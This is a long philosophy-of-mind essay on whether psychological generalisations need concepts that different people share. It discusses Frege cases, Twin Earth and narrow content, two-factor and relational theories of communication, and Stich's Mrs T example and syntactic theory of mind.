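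A law can hold despite exceptions if they are fairly rare and follow no pattern that the law should have captured. Most people do know that the dog behind the gate is a dog, and most sons can recognise their mothers. But in Aydede's example, the pattern is obvious. People in danger run towards Superman and feel safer when they think he is near, but the generalisation is false if "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". Nearly everyone in the city is in a Frege case here, and they all behave alike. Anybody who reads the comics can predict what they will do, so it isn't enough to call these cases exceptions.

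### Coarse enough to share, fine enough for Lois

Duhau Girola thinks that no theory could be both coarse enough for many people to share concepts and fine enough to separate Bob's two concepts of Einstein. She considers the suggestion that two symbols are the same type if the thinker is disposed to treat them as the same. This separates Oedipus's JOCASTA from his MY MOTHER, but it can't determine whether his JOCASTA is the same type as Jocasta's, because no one thinker has both symbols.

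The conflict is clearer in a case that Onofri takes from the philosopher Brian Loar. Paul understands the English word "arthritis". He moves to France and learns the word *arthrite* without realising that it names the same disease. He comes to believe that he has *arthrite* in his thigh and ankles, and that he also has arthritis in his ankles. He tells a bilingual doctor, in French, that he has *arthrite* in his ankles, and she agrees.

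The doctor has one concept of the disease and Paul has two. If both of his were the same as hers, they would be the same as each other, and he couldn't wonder which of his ailments was worse. So at most one of his concepts matches hers. His concept ARTHRITIS has more in common with hers, since he knows that arthritis doesn't occur in thighs. But he is using ARTHRITE in the conversation, so that concept should be the one that matches if people who understand each other share a thought.

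In 2016, Onofri concluded that the two demands were inconsistent, but he has since argued that they are compatible if two people's thoughts count as the same when both people know that the thoughts are about the same thing. Bourdoncle replies in *Shareability of Thought and Frege's Constraint* that this criterion, as it stands, doesn't handle Frege cases correctly. Duhau Girola gives up publicity instead. She observes that many generalisations hold simply because people live in the same environment and so refer to the same things, and she thinks similarity between concepts will explain the rest. But she counts concepts as similar enough whenever the generalisation applies, so, as before, similarity can't also explain why it applies.

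The conflict is less damaging for psychology than for a theory of concepts, because psychologists can use two relations. They can compare different people's thoughts by what they refer to, and distinguish the symbols within one person's mind without asking whether anyone else has the same ones. Oedipus then shares with other people the desire not to marry his mother, and we can explain why he married her by saying that he had two unconnected symbols for her. This lets us keep the generalisations about the gate and about thirst, and still explain why some people don't conform to them.

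The generalisation about Superman seems to need both relations at once, but we may be able to restate it. People run towards Superman because they think he can fly and will rescue them, so we can say that people in danger run towards someone who they believe can fly and will help them. Lois, sitting near Clark, doesn't believe that anyone who can fly is in the room, so the new version makes no false prediction about her. It requires only that her concepts of flying and helping have the same reference as Jimmy's, not that she has the same symbol as he does. The same approach works for the *chien*, since the islander doesn't believe that an animal that bites is behind the gate.

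When people can think of the same property in two ways, for example as being water and as being H<sub>2</sub>O, a generalisation restated by this method may need restating again. The method also fails for Bob, who believes the same things about both his Einsteins. But this loses no generalisation about people at large, because none depends on which of the two Einsteins Bob has in mind.

### Same behaviour, different stuff

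Reference can also differ when behaviour is the same. In another thought experiment, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H<sub>2</sub>O. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an atom-for-atom duplicate on Twin Earth (ignoring the water in their bodies). Oscar's thoughts are about water, and his twin's are about XYZ. Both get thirsty, say "I want some water" and turn on the tap. Yet if reference is content, the generalisation "thirsty people seek water" is true only of Oscar.

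Burge's patient could have a similar twin, a man with the same aches and history in a community whose doctors also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. The twin would have a different concept, and he would be right to say that he had "arthritis" in his thigh.

In 1987, before he adopted informational atomism, Fodor thought that a science should classify things by their causal powers, and that Oscar and his twin have the same ones. Oscar gets H<sub>2</sub>O when he asks for water and his twin gets XYZ, but Oscar would get XYZ too if he were on Twin Earth. We have to compare their powers in the same surroundings. If one man lifts a chair and another can't lift his because someone has nailed it to the floor, they may still be equally strong.

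Jones and colleagues describe a harder case. Suppose that XYZ boils at 101°C. When Oscar and his twin each say "water boils at 100°C", Oscar says something true and his twin something false, so their beliefs seem to have had different effects. Fodor replied that by this reasoning their brain states would also have different causal powers, which he found grotesque. Jones and colleagues aren't convinced. Oscar's brain state causes him to speak, and what he says is true, but it isn't obvious that the brain state caused him to say something true. They add that Fodor doesn't need to win this argument, because if a science may put duplicates in different classes, Twin Earth doesn't count against ordinary contents.

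Fodor's solution was *narrow content*, which duplicates share. He defined it as a function from contexts to ordinary, or *broad*, contents. For the thought that both men express by saying "water is wet", the function *f* gives:

- *f*(Earth) = that H<sub>2</sub>O is wet
- *f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if they have the same function. Similarly, the sentence "I am hungry" is about a different person when a different person says it, but the rule for working out who it is about stays the same.

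One complaint is that nobody can say what Oscar and his twin both think. They don't both think that water is wet, or that XYZ is. Jones and colleagues think this problem is easy to solve. They use "believes that [*p*]" for a state shared by everyone who believes that *p* and all their duplicates. The generalisation "Thirsty people who believe that [there is water in the kitchen] go to the kitchen" then covers both men.

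Jones and colleagues have a more serious objection, based on Fodor's own account of what it would take to vindicate folk psychology. The states it describes must be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of common sense must be largely true of them. Jones and colleagues suspect that states classified by narrow content fail the first and third conditions. A function from contexts to contents isn't true or false, and Fodor himself says that broad content is what we can evaluate. One could reply that a narrow content becomes true or false once we fix the context, as "I am hungry" does once we know who is speaking. But then it is still the broad content that is true or false, as folk psychology expects beliefs to be.

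People who refer to the same thing may also differ in narrow content. Suppose that in another world breeders work with dogs, but the people who write books and signs use "dog" for foxes. In that world, the breeder's thoughts would presumably be about dogs, because she deals with the animals directly. The islander's would be about foxes, because he relies on books. So the two have different functions and, by Fodor's definition, different narrow contents. (With the bracketed version they still share a belief, but only because they already share the broad one.) Narrow content therefore preserves generalisations about duplicates, who don't exist, but puts at risk those about the breeder and the islander.

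In a milder case, a Londoner and a Bostonian may both put out food because they think a hungry robin is in the garden, although British and North American robins are different species. If reference is content, they fall under different generalisations about robins, but they also both fall under one about hungry birds. Similarly, "thirsty people seek something to drink" covers both Oscar and his twin. When a generalisation about a narrow kind separates people who behave alike, one about a broader kind will usually cover them all, so we don't need a new sort of content to do so.

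Jacob reports that Fodor himself gave up narrow content when he adopted informational atomism.

### Reference and role together

*Two-factor* theories keep both reference and conceptual role. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that a belief's content consists of the condition under which it is true, which reference determines, and its conceptual role. Block holds a similar view, but stresses that reference and role are two aspects of meaning rather than two kinds of content. Burge's patient and his doctor have beliefs with the same truth condition but different roles. Lois's beliefs about Superman and Clark differ in the same way, though one person holds both.

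Fodor objected that nothing in a two-factor theory makes a thought's role match its reference. A thought might get the truth condition that dogs are animals from its causal links to the world, and the truth condition that grass is purple from its role. Senor replies that this misrepresents the theory, because only reference supplies a truth condition, and role adds how the thinker represents the situation. If each factor supplied a truth condition, the theory would be hopeless, because the two conditions would either conflict or make one of the factors redundant. Senor's reply seems to answer Fodor's objection as he stated it, though a two-factor theorist might still want to explain why the roles of people's thoughts usually suit what the thoughts are about.

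If holism is true of roles, no two people share the whole pair, but they can still share its first member. Senor argues that this is often enough. His example is "if you eat peanuts, you want to eat more peanuts", other things being equal. We can't replace "peanuts" with a variable, because it isn't true that people who eat *x* want more *x*, whatever *x* is (he mentions Brussels sprouts). So the generalisation is about peanuts in particular. But it doesn't matter whether people think peanuts are bad for their cholesterol or are what elephants like best. After eating some, they have a desire that only more peanuts will satisfy.

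Block's example is a tendency to avoid wide open spaces. If people have this tendency no matter how they describe the spaces to themselves, we can predict that Fred will take a city street rather than cross Copley Square, without knowing whether he thinks of the square as "Copley Square" or just as "that".

Senor expects generalisations like these, which depend only on truth or satisfaction conditions, to play a minor part in psychology. He puts more weight on principles with variables, and on grouping many slightly different contents together as one coarse content. He admits that it would be good to have a principled way of deciding which contents belong in the group. His own theory provides one, which is to include every belief that is true if and only if a dangerous dog is behind the gate. The beliefs of the breeder, the phobic and the islander all qualify, so reference may matter more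 to his defence than he allows.

A two-factor theory can explain why Lois stays at her desk by citing the role of her concept CLARK KENT. But if roles vary from person to person, that explanation can't become a law about everyone. Fodor's theory has the same limitation, and Aydede remarks that Fodor's pairs of references and symbols look much like the two-factor theorist's pairs of references and roles once symbols are grouped by role. The theories differ on whether the second member of the pair is part of a belief's content, but they preserve the same generalisations across people, namely those for which reference is enough.

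### Bachelors, Tuesdays and Santa Claus

Jacob rejects informational atomism for three reasons. The first is that it leaves content explaining too little. WATER and H<sub>2</sub>O have the same content on Fodor's theory, yet someone may drink from a mug because he believes that it contains water, and have no belief about H<sub>2</sub>O at all. If only the symbols differ, they seem to explain his behaviour, and content seems to explain nothing. This argument goes too far if it is meant as an objection to generalisations about reference. The symbols explain how this person comes to drink, but not what he has in common with other people who end up drinking water, whose symbols may be quite different.

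Jacob also rejects Fodor's argument that no ability could be part of having a concept. Fodor argues that abilities often don't combine the way concepts do. For example, someone may be good at recognising pets and fish but bad at recognising pet fish. Jacob replies that only the contents of concepts have to combine. If everything required for having a concept had to combine, Fodor's own theory would fail too, since no one's brain has ever locked onto naturally blue dogs, though we can all think about them. So Fodor can't use this argument to exclude every ability and inference in advance.

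The third objection is that many concepts don't seem to have lawful links to anything. Bachelors have no effects on people's brains *as* bachelors. Being unmarried is a legal status, and Xanthippe became a widow the moment Socrates died, however far away she was. Jacob would exempt legal concepts and the days of the week from the theory, and say that having them depends on knowing how certain words are related in meaning. The generalisation "People who think that the bins are emptied on Tuesdays put them out on Monday night" would then depend on a few shared inferences, such as that Tuesday follows Monday. It is safe because practically everybody accepts those inferences, not because they refer to the same day.

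Other concepts have nothing to refer to. Piattelli-Palmarini (2020), in *Minds with meanings (pace Fodor and Pylyshyn)*, argues that a purely referential theory has particular trouble with fictional characters and things that don't exist. Children who believe that Santa Claus is coming hang up their stockings, but Santa Claus doesn't exist. If these children could share only what their beliefs refer to, they would have no more in common with each other than with children who believe in the tooth fairy.

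Abstract concepts cause a different problem. If there is a property of fairness, and the two employees who understood fair pay differently both refer to it, then they want the same thing and one of them is mistaken about what it requires. But their manager still can't predict from this what either of them will ask for.

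## Can communication make a concept shared when beliefs differ?

The breeder, the phobic and the islander talk to one another about dogs, and each learned the word "dog" from people who had learned it from somebody else. Some philosophers think that connections like these make a concept shared. On their view, two people can have the same concept even if they agree about very little, provided that the right kind of link connects their uses of it.

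Valente (2020), in *Thinking Alike*, uses an analogy he developed with Víctor Verdejo to explain how this differs from other theories. Whether one woman is taller than another depends only on their heights, but whether she is south of the other depends on where they both are, which we couldn't find out by examining the two women. Most theories treat sharing a concept like the comparison of heights, so we check whether what each person has in mind matches. *Relational* theories treat it more like the comparison of places.

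### The stockbroker on the train

People can refer to the same thing and still fail to understand each other, which is one reason to look for links. In a 1976 example from Brian Loar, Smith and Jones see a certain man on the train every morning and have just been talking about him. They are now watching a television interview, and neither realises that the guest is the man from the train. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the guest, but Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones has misunderstood the remark even though he has the right man in mind, which Valente puts down to luck.

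A similar misunderstanding could get someone bitten. Suppose the breeder and the islander have been chatting about a dog they often see in the park. The breeder hears a growl behind the gate and says "That one bites", meaning the dog she can hear. The islander thinks she means the dog in the park, and opens the gate. In fact it is the same dog. He now believes, of the dog behind the gate, that it bites, but this doesn't stop him from opening the gate because he doesn't realise that the dog from the park is behind it.

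This is a Frege case spread over two people. As before, we can explain why he opened the gate by saying that he didn't believe an animal that bites was behind it. But sameness of reference doesn't explain what went wrong in the conversation.

### From one mind to a tradition

In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter start with links between thoughts in a single mind. Suppose you see a photograph of Emmanuel Macron in his office. You think that he is the youngest French head of state since Napoleon, wonder whether he is shorter than Napoleon, and notice a novel by Stendhal on his desk. It seems obvious, without any reasoning, that all these thoughts are about one man. You can't imagine this being false, and no evidence could make you more certain of it. If you instead suspected that a boy called Emmanuel, whom you knew as a child, grew up to be Macron, you could still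 make sense of doubting it even after you became convinced.

They call this the appearance of *de jure* sameness, meaning that sameness of topic seems guaranteed rather than discovered. It is only an appearance, because you can still ask whether two of your thoughts really were about the same person. They suggest that the appearance comes from mental files, which store together whatever a thinker treats as information about one topic.

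Reasoning seems to require links of this kind. Someone who thinks that Hesperus is bright and that Hesperus is a planet can conclude that there is a bright planet. If she needed a premise that her two thoughts were about the same thing, she would need further premises to connect that one with the others, and so on forever. The philosopher John Campbell concluded that at some point she must rely on the sameness without a premise, which he called *trading on identity*.

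Schroeter and Schroeter think that the same relation holds between people. When someone says "Macron", you automatically connect the word with your own file, and it seems as obvious that she is talking about Macron as that your own thoughts were about him. Memory also links your present thoughts to your past ones. Chains of such links run through a community and back into its history, and together they form a *representational tradition*. The islander joined the tradition for "dog" when he first read the word in a book.

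An interpreter has to work out what the tradition as a whole is about. She first asks what interests have kept it going. For example, people may call some actions "free" because they want to know whether the agent really caused them, or whom to praise and blame. She then looks for whatever best serves those interests. If praise and blame matter most, free actions are those that people are accountable for, which may require that they could reflect on what they were doing. People who disagree about all this can still share the concept, because the right interpretation is one that they could justify to one another.

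Sometimes no single interpretation fits every use of a word. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland until, as the story goes, Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. An unbroken chain connects the early uses with ours, but they are so different that no one place fits both. The interpreter therefore divides the tradition in two and says that the early users had a different concept from ours.

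Beliefs still matter on this account, because a large enough divergence splits a tradition, but no particular belief is required. Someone could deny that Macron is president, or even that he is human, and still be contradicting the rest of us about Macron. The islander also doesn't have to think of dogs as "whatever the experts call dogs". Schroeter and Schroeter (2016) argue in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* that causal and historical links between people's thoughts explain why his concept depends on his community.

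The account also applies to the two employees who disagreed about fair pay. In *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh similarly say that lawyers who disagree about what defamation or culpability is have the same topic because of how their thoughts are related, though they understand it differently. By this reasoning, the employees share the concept of fairness and really do disagree, but sharing the concept doesn't help their manager any more than sharing a reference did.

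### Taking people at their word

Prosser (2019), in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, distinguishes two ways of understanding what someone says. One is *interpretive* communication. Suppose Jones tells Brown that Smith is tall. Brown might treat Jones's speech rather like a foreign language and rely on the assumption that Jones's word "Smith" stands for the person Brown calls Smith. If the assumption is false, Brown will end up with an unjustified belief about the wrong person.

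Now suppose Jones says that beech trees are tall. Like Putnam, Brown can't tell a beech from an elm. He comes to believe that beech trees are tall without making any assumption about what Jones means by "beech". He couldn't have matched her word with the wrong kind of tree, because he has no independent idea of which trees beeches are. Prosser calls this *transparent* communication and holds that people who communicate this way think of the trees under the same mode of presentation.

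Prosser thinks transparent communication is common even when both people know the subject well, because speakers of a language fix the reference of its words together. One speaker can't make the English word "London" refer to Paris, and could only invent a new word with the same spelling. Brown may be wrong about which word he heard, for instance if Jones knows a different Smith. But once Brown has recognised the word, it is settled that he and Jones are referring to the same thing.

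The same is true of words like "that" and "he", if the speakers keep track of which uses belong together. On this account, Jones misunderstood the remark about the stockbroker because he linked Smith's "he" to their conversation about the train.

### Which comes first?

Frege too thought that people must share a thought before they can disagree. Otherwise, he said, a contradiction between two people would be like a war with the inhabitants of Mars. On relational theories, people instead come to share concepts by communicating. Prosser says that on the traditional view a shared mode of presentation is "a coincidence of individual achievements", whereas he thinks speakers achieve it together.

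Schroeter argues in *Bootstrapping our way to samesaying* that when people seem to one another to be talking about the same thing, this helps make it true that they are. Everyone who uses the word "dog" assumes that other people are talking about the same animals, and most people will accept correction if they call a fox a dog. This gives an interpreter a good reason to assign the same reference to everyone's use of the word. The idea isn't circular, because a hearer can connect a word with their own mental file without already sharing a concept with the speaker.

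Trafford and Tillas, in *Communicating Content*, defend something closer to the traditional order. They think that people learn concepts from things in the world whose properties regularly occur together, and that the resulting partial overlap between people's concepts makes communication possible. Both sides may be right about different concepts. A toddler could hardly learn the word "dog" without grouping dogs together roughly as her parents do, whereas few people could acquire the concept of culpability without hearing others talk about it.

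Communication may not require shared thoughts. Valente and Onofri argue for this using Kripke's example of Peter, who thinks that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician were different men. Wendy knows they were the same man. At a concert she tells Peter that Paderewski has musical talent, and he believes her. At a political rally she says it again, and this time he doesn't believe her, because he thinks she means the politician. She expressed the same belief twice, and Peter seems to have understood her both times. But, as with Paul's two concepts of arthritis, his two thoughts can't both have been the same as hers, since he rationally accepted one and rejected the other.

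Peter took one name for two, so one might reply that he misunderstood Wendy. To avoid this objection, Valente and Onofri give a version without names. At a party Wendy tells a man "You have musical talent", and later she tells him the same thing at the rally, where Peter doesn't recognise him. Peter can see whom she is talking to both times, so it is hard to say he misunderstood her. Valente and Onofri tentatively conclude that understanding someone doesn't require having the same thoughts as them, although they admit that we then need another account of what it does require.

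Valente gives an example in a chapter on disagreement. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name "Neptune" for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Valente imagines that he had a brother, Baptiste, who knew only that Neptune was an astronomical object Le Verrier constantly talked about. If the rules people follow in using a word determine their concepts, the brothers had different concepts. Yet they could talk about Neptune and disagree about it. Valente thinks this is because Baptiste used the name for whatever Le Verrier used it for, so, unlike Jones, he could know that they were referring to the same thing if they were referring to anything.

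If this is right, communication and disagreement no longer give us a strong reason to believe in publicity, though the argument from psychological generalisations is a separate matter. Schroeter and Schroeter accept that people can communicate without sharing concepts, but they think we need shared concepts to explain other things, such as how one person's claim can logically contradict another's and how people can investigate a question together.

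### People who have never met

Communication links can only unite people in the same chain, and many generalisations apply more widely. Valente and Verdejo ask us to imagine that Atlantis existed, and that its people never met anyone else and disappeared without trace. Nothing links their thoughts to ours, even indirectly. Still, they could have had scientific or moral views that contradict our own, and they presumably wanted water when they were thirsty.

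A relational theorist might say that two people share a concept if they *could* have been linked. Valente and Verdejo reply that this would apply to almost any two concepts with the same reference, so the links would no longer help explain which concepts are shared. The theorist could instead leave basic concepts such as FOOD and WATER to a different theory, but Valente and Verdejo object that a theory of shared concepts ought to explain the basic ones first.

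This second reply works better for psychology than they allow. Shared reference is enough for generalisations about thirsty people, whether or not those people have ever met. Communicative links might help with the concepts that gave reference trouble. Children who believe that Santa Claus is coming can't share a reference to Santa Claus, because he doesn't exist, but they belong to one tradition, and children who believe in the tooth fairy belong to another. People outside the relevant traditions have no beliefs about Tuesdays, so it doesn't matter that communicative links can't reach those people.

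However, the link alone doesn't explain why children hang up their stockings. A child who had heard only the name "Santa Claus" would belong to the tradition but wouldn't hang hers up. The others do so because people passed on certain beliefs along with the name. Similarly, the islander would have opened the gate if nobody had told him that dogs bite. Schroeter and Schroeter point out that traditions carry information and that people in them correct one another, so their members tend to understand things in broadly similar ways. Communication is therefore important in psychology because it helps to explain why so many people have the beliefs that a generalisation mentions.

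### Concepts that explain and concepts that correct

Even people who talk to one another can share a linked concept without behaving alike. If Ann and Ben both believe that a bear is about to attack Ann, Prosser would say that they can share this belief, even though Ann thinks "it is about to attack me" and Ben thinks "it is about to attack her". But they will probably act differently, and Prosser explains this by a further belief each has about their own relation to the person in danger.

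Valente and Verdejo doubt that this solves the problem. Someone with a meeting at noon gets up only when she thinks that it is noon *now*. She may know that "now" and "noon" refer to the same time, and reason from one to the other without a pause, but only the thought about now makes her get up. If the link makes these one concept, we can't use the concept to predict what she will do. Prosser can answer that she gets up because she also believes that noon is the present moment. But then a generalisation about people with meetings has to mention that belief as well as the shared one.

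Neither Prosser nor the Schroeters offer their theories as a foundation for psychological laws. Prosser agrees with the philosopher Richard Heck that such laws can cover people who don't share modes of presentation. The Schroeters say that concepts, on their account, are standards for correcting one's thinking, and accept that another account may better explain how people actually reason.

One of their examples shows that these two purposes can require different ways of counting a person's concepts. A man once saw the singer Pavarotti floating in Lake Taupo. Later, without his knowledge, someone moved him to Twin Earth, where after many years he sees Pavarotti's double floating in a hotel pool. He concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. Schroeter and Schroeter say that his memory and his new belief contain different concepts, so his inference is invalid, although he has no way of noticing.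 Separating the concepts lets his old memory remain true. But to predict what he will conclude, we should treat him as having one concept, because he keeps all this information in one mental file.

### Does sharing carry over?

Sharing a concept ought to be transitive, which similarity isn't, and Prosser concedes that his relation doesn't guarantee transitivity either. Ann and Carol might pronounce "beech" so differently that they don't recognise each other's word, although Ben recognises both. Prosser compares the problem to puzzles about personal identity in which one person seems to split into two. He suggests that we can truthfully say that people share a concept even though the underlying relation isn't strict identity.

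Counting indirect links would connect Ann with Carol through Ben, but it makes Peter's case worse, because both of his Paderewski files are linked to Wendy's single file and the chain therefore joins two concepts that he keeps apart. Schroeter and Schroeter answer that Peter isn't fully competent with the public concept. They say their theory needs a further condition to exclude such cases, but they don't try to formulate it.

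Samuel Cumming holds that people share concepts only if their concepts pair up one to one. Valente and Verdejo object that this excludes too many people. Suppose Paderewski overhears his closest friends praising a pianist called Paderewski and is too modest to realise that they mean him. He now has two concepts where they have one, so on Cumming's view he no longer shares with any of them the concept he expresses by his own name.

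Gradual change is also a problem, because the man on Twin Earth eventually has thoughts about Pavarotti's double but doesn't start having them at any particular moment. Schroeter and Schroeter treat sharp boundaries between concepts as a useful idealisation, like the ideal gas laws' assumption that molecules are points that don't interact. They advise against relying on transitivity across a period of change.

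This matters less for psychological generalisations than it did when they were supposed to depend on similarity. Ann, Ben and Carol all refer to beeches, and having the same reference is transitive. A law about people who want to plant a beech can therefore cover all three, regardless of which of them recognise each other's pronunciation.

### Thinkers without words

These theories link different people's thoughts mostly through language, which leaves out animals and babies. A thirsty dog that sees its bowl and smells the water in it may well connect the two in its own mind, but it has no words to link its thoughts with those of other dogs. Prosser does say that the coordination words achieve between people matters, rather than the words themselves. Pointing or following someone's gaze might therefore link a baby's thoughts with her mother's, but it wouldn't link the thoughts of two dogs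 that drink from different ponds.

Babies raise an odder difficulty. Suppose a baby thinks about water before she can talk, and keeps adding to the same mental file after she learns the word "water". Memory links her early thoughts to her later ones, and language links those to ours, so her early thoughts seem to belong to our tradition too. They wouldn't have belonged to it if she had never learned to talk. But whether she will learn to talk next year has nothing to do with why she is reaching for a cup of water now.

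## Can psychology do without contents that thinkers share?

Theories of similarity, reference and communication each propose something that the breeder, the phobic and the islander have in common. A bolder reply to the holist is that psychology could work even if no two people's beliefs had the same content. Whether this is right depends on which generalisations psychology needs.

### Whose contents have to match?

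We can call "Thirsty people seek water" a *specific* generalisation because it mentions a particular content. Horgan and Woodward's principle about desire and action mentions no particular content and relates only a person's own attitudes to one another, so we can call it *within-person*. *Between-person* generalisations relate what one person thinks to what another thinks.

| Type | Example | Where contents have to match |
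|---|---|---|
| Specific | Thirsty people seek water | In everyone it covers |
| Within-person | Whoever wants P, and believes that doing A will bring about P, tends to do A | Between a person's own desire and belief |
| Between-person | People who hear from someone they trust that P tend to believe that P | Between speaker and hearer |

Within-person generalisations are common in philosophers' accounts of the mind. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, gives as a typical law that someone who believes a conditional and its antecedent tends to infer its consequent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, believing something typically causes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Neither generalisation refers to particular subject matter, such as dogs or water.

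Such generalisations can be true of everyone even if no two people share a content, just as nearly everybody can open their front door with their own key. So one principle can cover all three people at the gate even if strict holism is true.

But the principle can't explain by itself why anyone stopped at the gate. We also need to know that the growl gave the breeder her belief about a dog. Hearing that a dog is there already has a content, so it doesn't help to add that people who see or hear that P come to believe that P. Something has to connect the dog, or its noise, with one belief rather than another, and a generalisation that does this is specific. The same problem arises with action, where deciding to leave the gate shut has to stop her from opening it. A strict holist could write separate rules for each person, but that would mean a separate psychology for each person.

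A psychologist who wants to predict what the islander will do has a similar difficulty. She can't use the principle until she fills in P and A. If she writes that he wants not to be bitten, she is using her own concept of biting, which he doesn't have if strict holism is true. She could label his states "desire 17" and "belief 43" instead. She would then know that if belief 43 is about how to satisfy desire 17, he will act on it, but she wouldn't know whether acting on it has anything to do with a gate.

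She can avoid this problem by letting P stand for a situation in the world, such as one in which no dog bites him. That is a good solution, but it works because his desire and her description of it concern the same situation. Within-person principles therefore seem to reduce psychology's need for shared contents without removing it.

Between-person generalisations, which relate one person's mental states to another's, are harder still for the strict holist. People like those who agree with them, for example, and a child who sees her father trying to open a box may try to open it too. Much of social psychology seems to depend on such generalisations. But if no two people can think the same thing, nobody has ever believed what someone else told them, and replacing a particular content with the letter P doesn't help. Fodor's argument about water doesn't use between-person generalisations, though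 they arguably make a stronger case for publicity than his example of thirst does.

One could restate the generalisation about testimony in terms of sentences, so that people who trust a speaker come to accept the sentence she uttered. This requires only that they share a language. But people often remember what they were told and forget the wording, and someone who is told in French about a dangerous dog can warn her friends in English. It is more natural to say that the hearer acquires a belief that is true in the same circumstances as the speaker's. Sameness of reference is enough for that, except in cases like that of Peter, who believed Wendy about Paderewski at the concert but not at the rally.

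### What Mrs T remembered

The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Fodor quoted as a typical holist, argued in 1983 that scientific psychology should stop using contents. His best-known example concerns Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. It comes from *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*.

As a young woman, Mrs T followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot things like where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't remember what a president did or who George Washington was. A few weeks before she died, if someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination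 was, or what dying was, and she didn't know whether she had died herself.

Did she still believe that McKinley was assassinated? Just about everyone Stich asked said no.

He uses this answer against theories that identify a belief by its *potential* causes and effects in the mind. On such a theory, Otto can share Stich's belief that all men are mortal even if he has never heard of Socrates, because if he learned that Socrates was a man, he would conclude that Socrates was mortal, just as Stich did. If Mrs T's illness erased her other beliefs and left this one untouched, she would draw all the old conclusions from it once the others were restored. By the theory's standard she would still have the belief, although hardly anybody would say so.

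Other cases are less clear. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from a physicist's. He also imagines future scientists with a radically new theory of hydrogen, who say that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. When people are asked whether these scientists believe what we believe when we say the same thing, they tend to answer "yes and no".

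Stich takes these cases to show that the content we ascribe to a belief depends more or less holistically on the believer's other beliefs. But they don't support the stronger view that every other belief matters. Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, points out that the beliefs Mrs T lost were closely connected with assassination, so her case shows at most that *some* other beliefs matter. Presumably nobody would have denied that she remembered McKinley's assassination when she had forgotten only something unrelated, such as where her knitting was.

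### Similar to what I would say

In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich explains what people are doing when they report beliefs. Suppose I say that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury. On his account, I am putting on a little performance of saying "lead floats on mercury", and claiming that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind my saying it sincerely. The word "that" works much as it does in "the boy went like that", said with a rude gesture. (Stich adapts this idea from Donald Davidson.)

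Two people's belief states can be similar in their typical causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. How much each similarity matters depends on the context. Stich imagines the producers of a quiz show discussing a child called Alice. If they are worried that she will win the grand prize, one of them can naturally say that she knows that E = mc². If Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to say that she didn't believe it at all. In the same way, the Soviet Union was more similar to Canada if the subject was climate, and to Cuba if it was politics.

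This explains why it is so natural to say that the breeder, the phobic and the islander all believe that a dangerous dog is behind the gate. We are interested in who will open it, and in that respect their beliefs are very similar. It also explains why nobody can say at what point Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Her belief just became less and less similar to ours. (Fodor could still ask what makes the surrounding beliefs similar, as he did of other similarity theories.)

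Stich's evidence about ordinary judgements is informal, and not all of it has held up. Hewson tested how people decide whether two beliefs are the same, and found that they favour a *narrow* account, in which only what is in the believers' heads counts. This is a problem for Stich's claim that reference matters to our everyday notion of belief. It doesn't affect the case of Mrs T, because the other beliefs she lost had been in her head.

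Stich concludes from this account of belief reports that contents are unsuitable for science. Whether a report is correct depends on the context and on how similar the believer is to the person making the report. If a psychologist can describe only people who are fairly similar to herself, she will miss generalisations about young children, people from very different cultures, people with brain damage, and animals.

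Aydede objects that Stich makes a major mistake in moving from a claim about belief *reports* to a claim about beliefs. Whether we call a man tall may depend on whether we are comparing him with jockeys or basketball players, but his height doesn't. Likewise, our reports could vary with our interests even if there were stable facts about what people believe. The dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* draws a related distinction between the beliefs people attribute to one another in ordinary life and the states that some cognitive scientists posit. But anyone who accepts such a distinction still has to explain how science should classify the states, and if it classifies them by content, the holist's argument applies again.

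### Laws about mental sentences

Stich's alternative is the *syntactic theory of mind*. The psychologist assigns each belief-like state in a person's brain to a formula, so that the causal relations between the states mirror the formal relations between the formulas. She doesn't have to interpret the formulas. One of Stich's laws is roughly that, for any formulas A and B, if someone has a belief-like state assigned to "if A then B" and comes to have one assigned to A, they will come to have one assigned to B.

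Stich imagines telling Mrs T that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio. She replies that, in that case, he is buried in Ohio. The law explains her reply without requiring us to decide what, if anything, she believes about McKinley. Stich thinks a psychology whose generalisations appeal to contents can't easily cover her case.

Aydede replies that syntactic types are just as hard to share as contents, a problem he also raised for Fodor's mental symbols. Stich uses the potential causes and effects of states in two people's heads to decide whether they are of the same type. To turn this into definitions, we could write out all the theory's generalisations as one long statement, replace the names of the states with blanks, and define each state as whatever fills its blank. But this works only if every blank has a different pattern of connections.

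The law about "if A then B" treats "dogs bite" in exactly the same way as "Paris is in France". If we swapped those two labels throughout our description of someone's mind, the law would still be true, so it can't tell the two states apart. Aydede calls laws like this L-generalisations, because they depend only on logical form. To distinguish the states, the theory also needs what he calls S-generalisations, which mention particular formulas. For example, people who come to have the formula "x is assassinated" usually come to have "x is dead".

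Mrs T is an exception to this generalisation, because she doesn't know whether McKinley is dead. So the syntactic theory can't identify her state either. Stich could answer that she would still conclude that McKinley was dead if we restored her belief that assassinated people are dead. This is true, but it only applies the law about "if A then B" again, and the same would be true of any formula. Connections with perception and movement don't help much. Aydede thinks they could identify at most a small class of states, such as those people have when they look at something.

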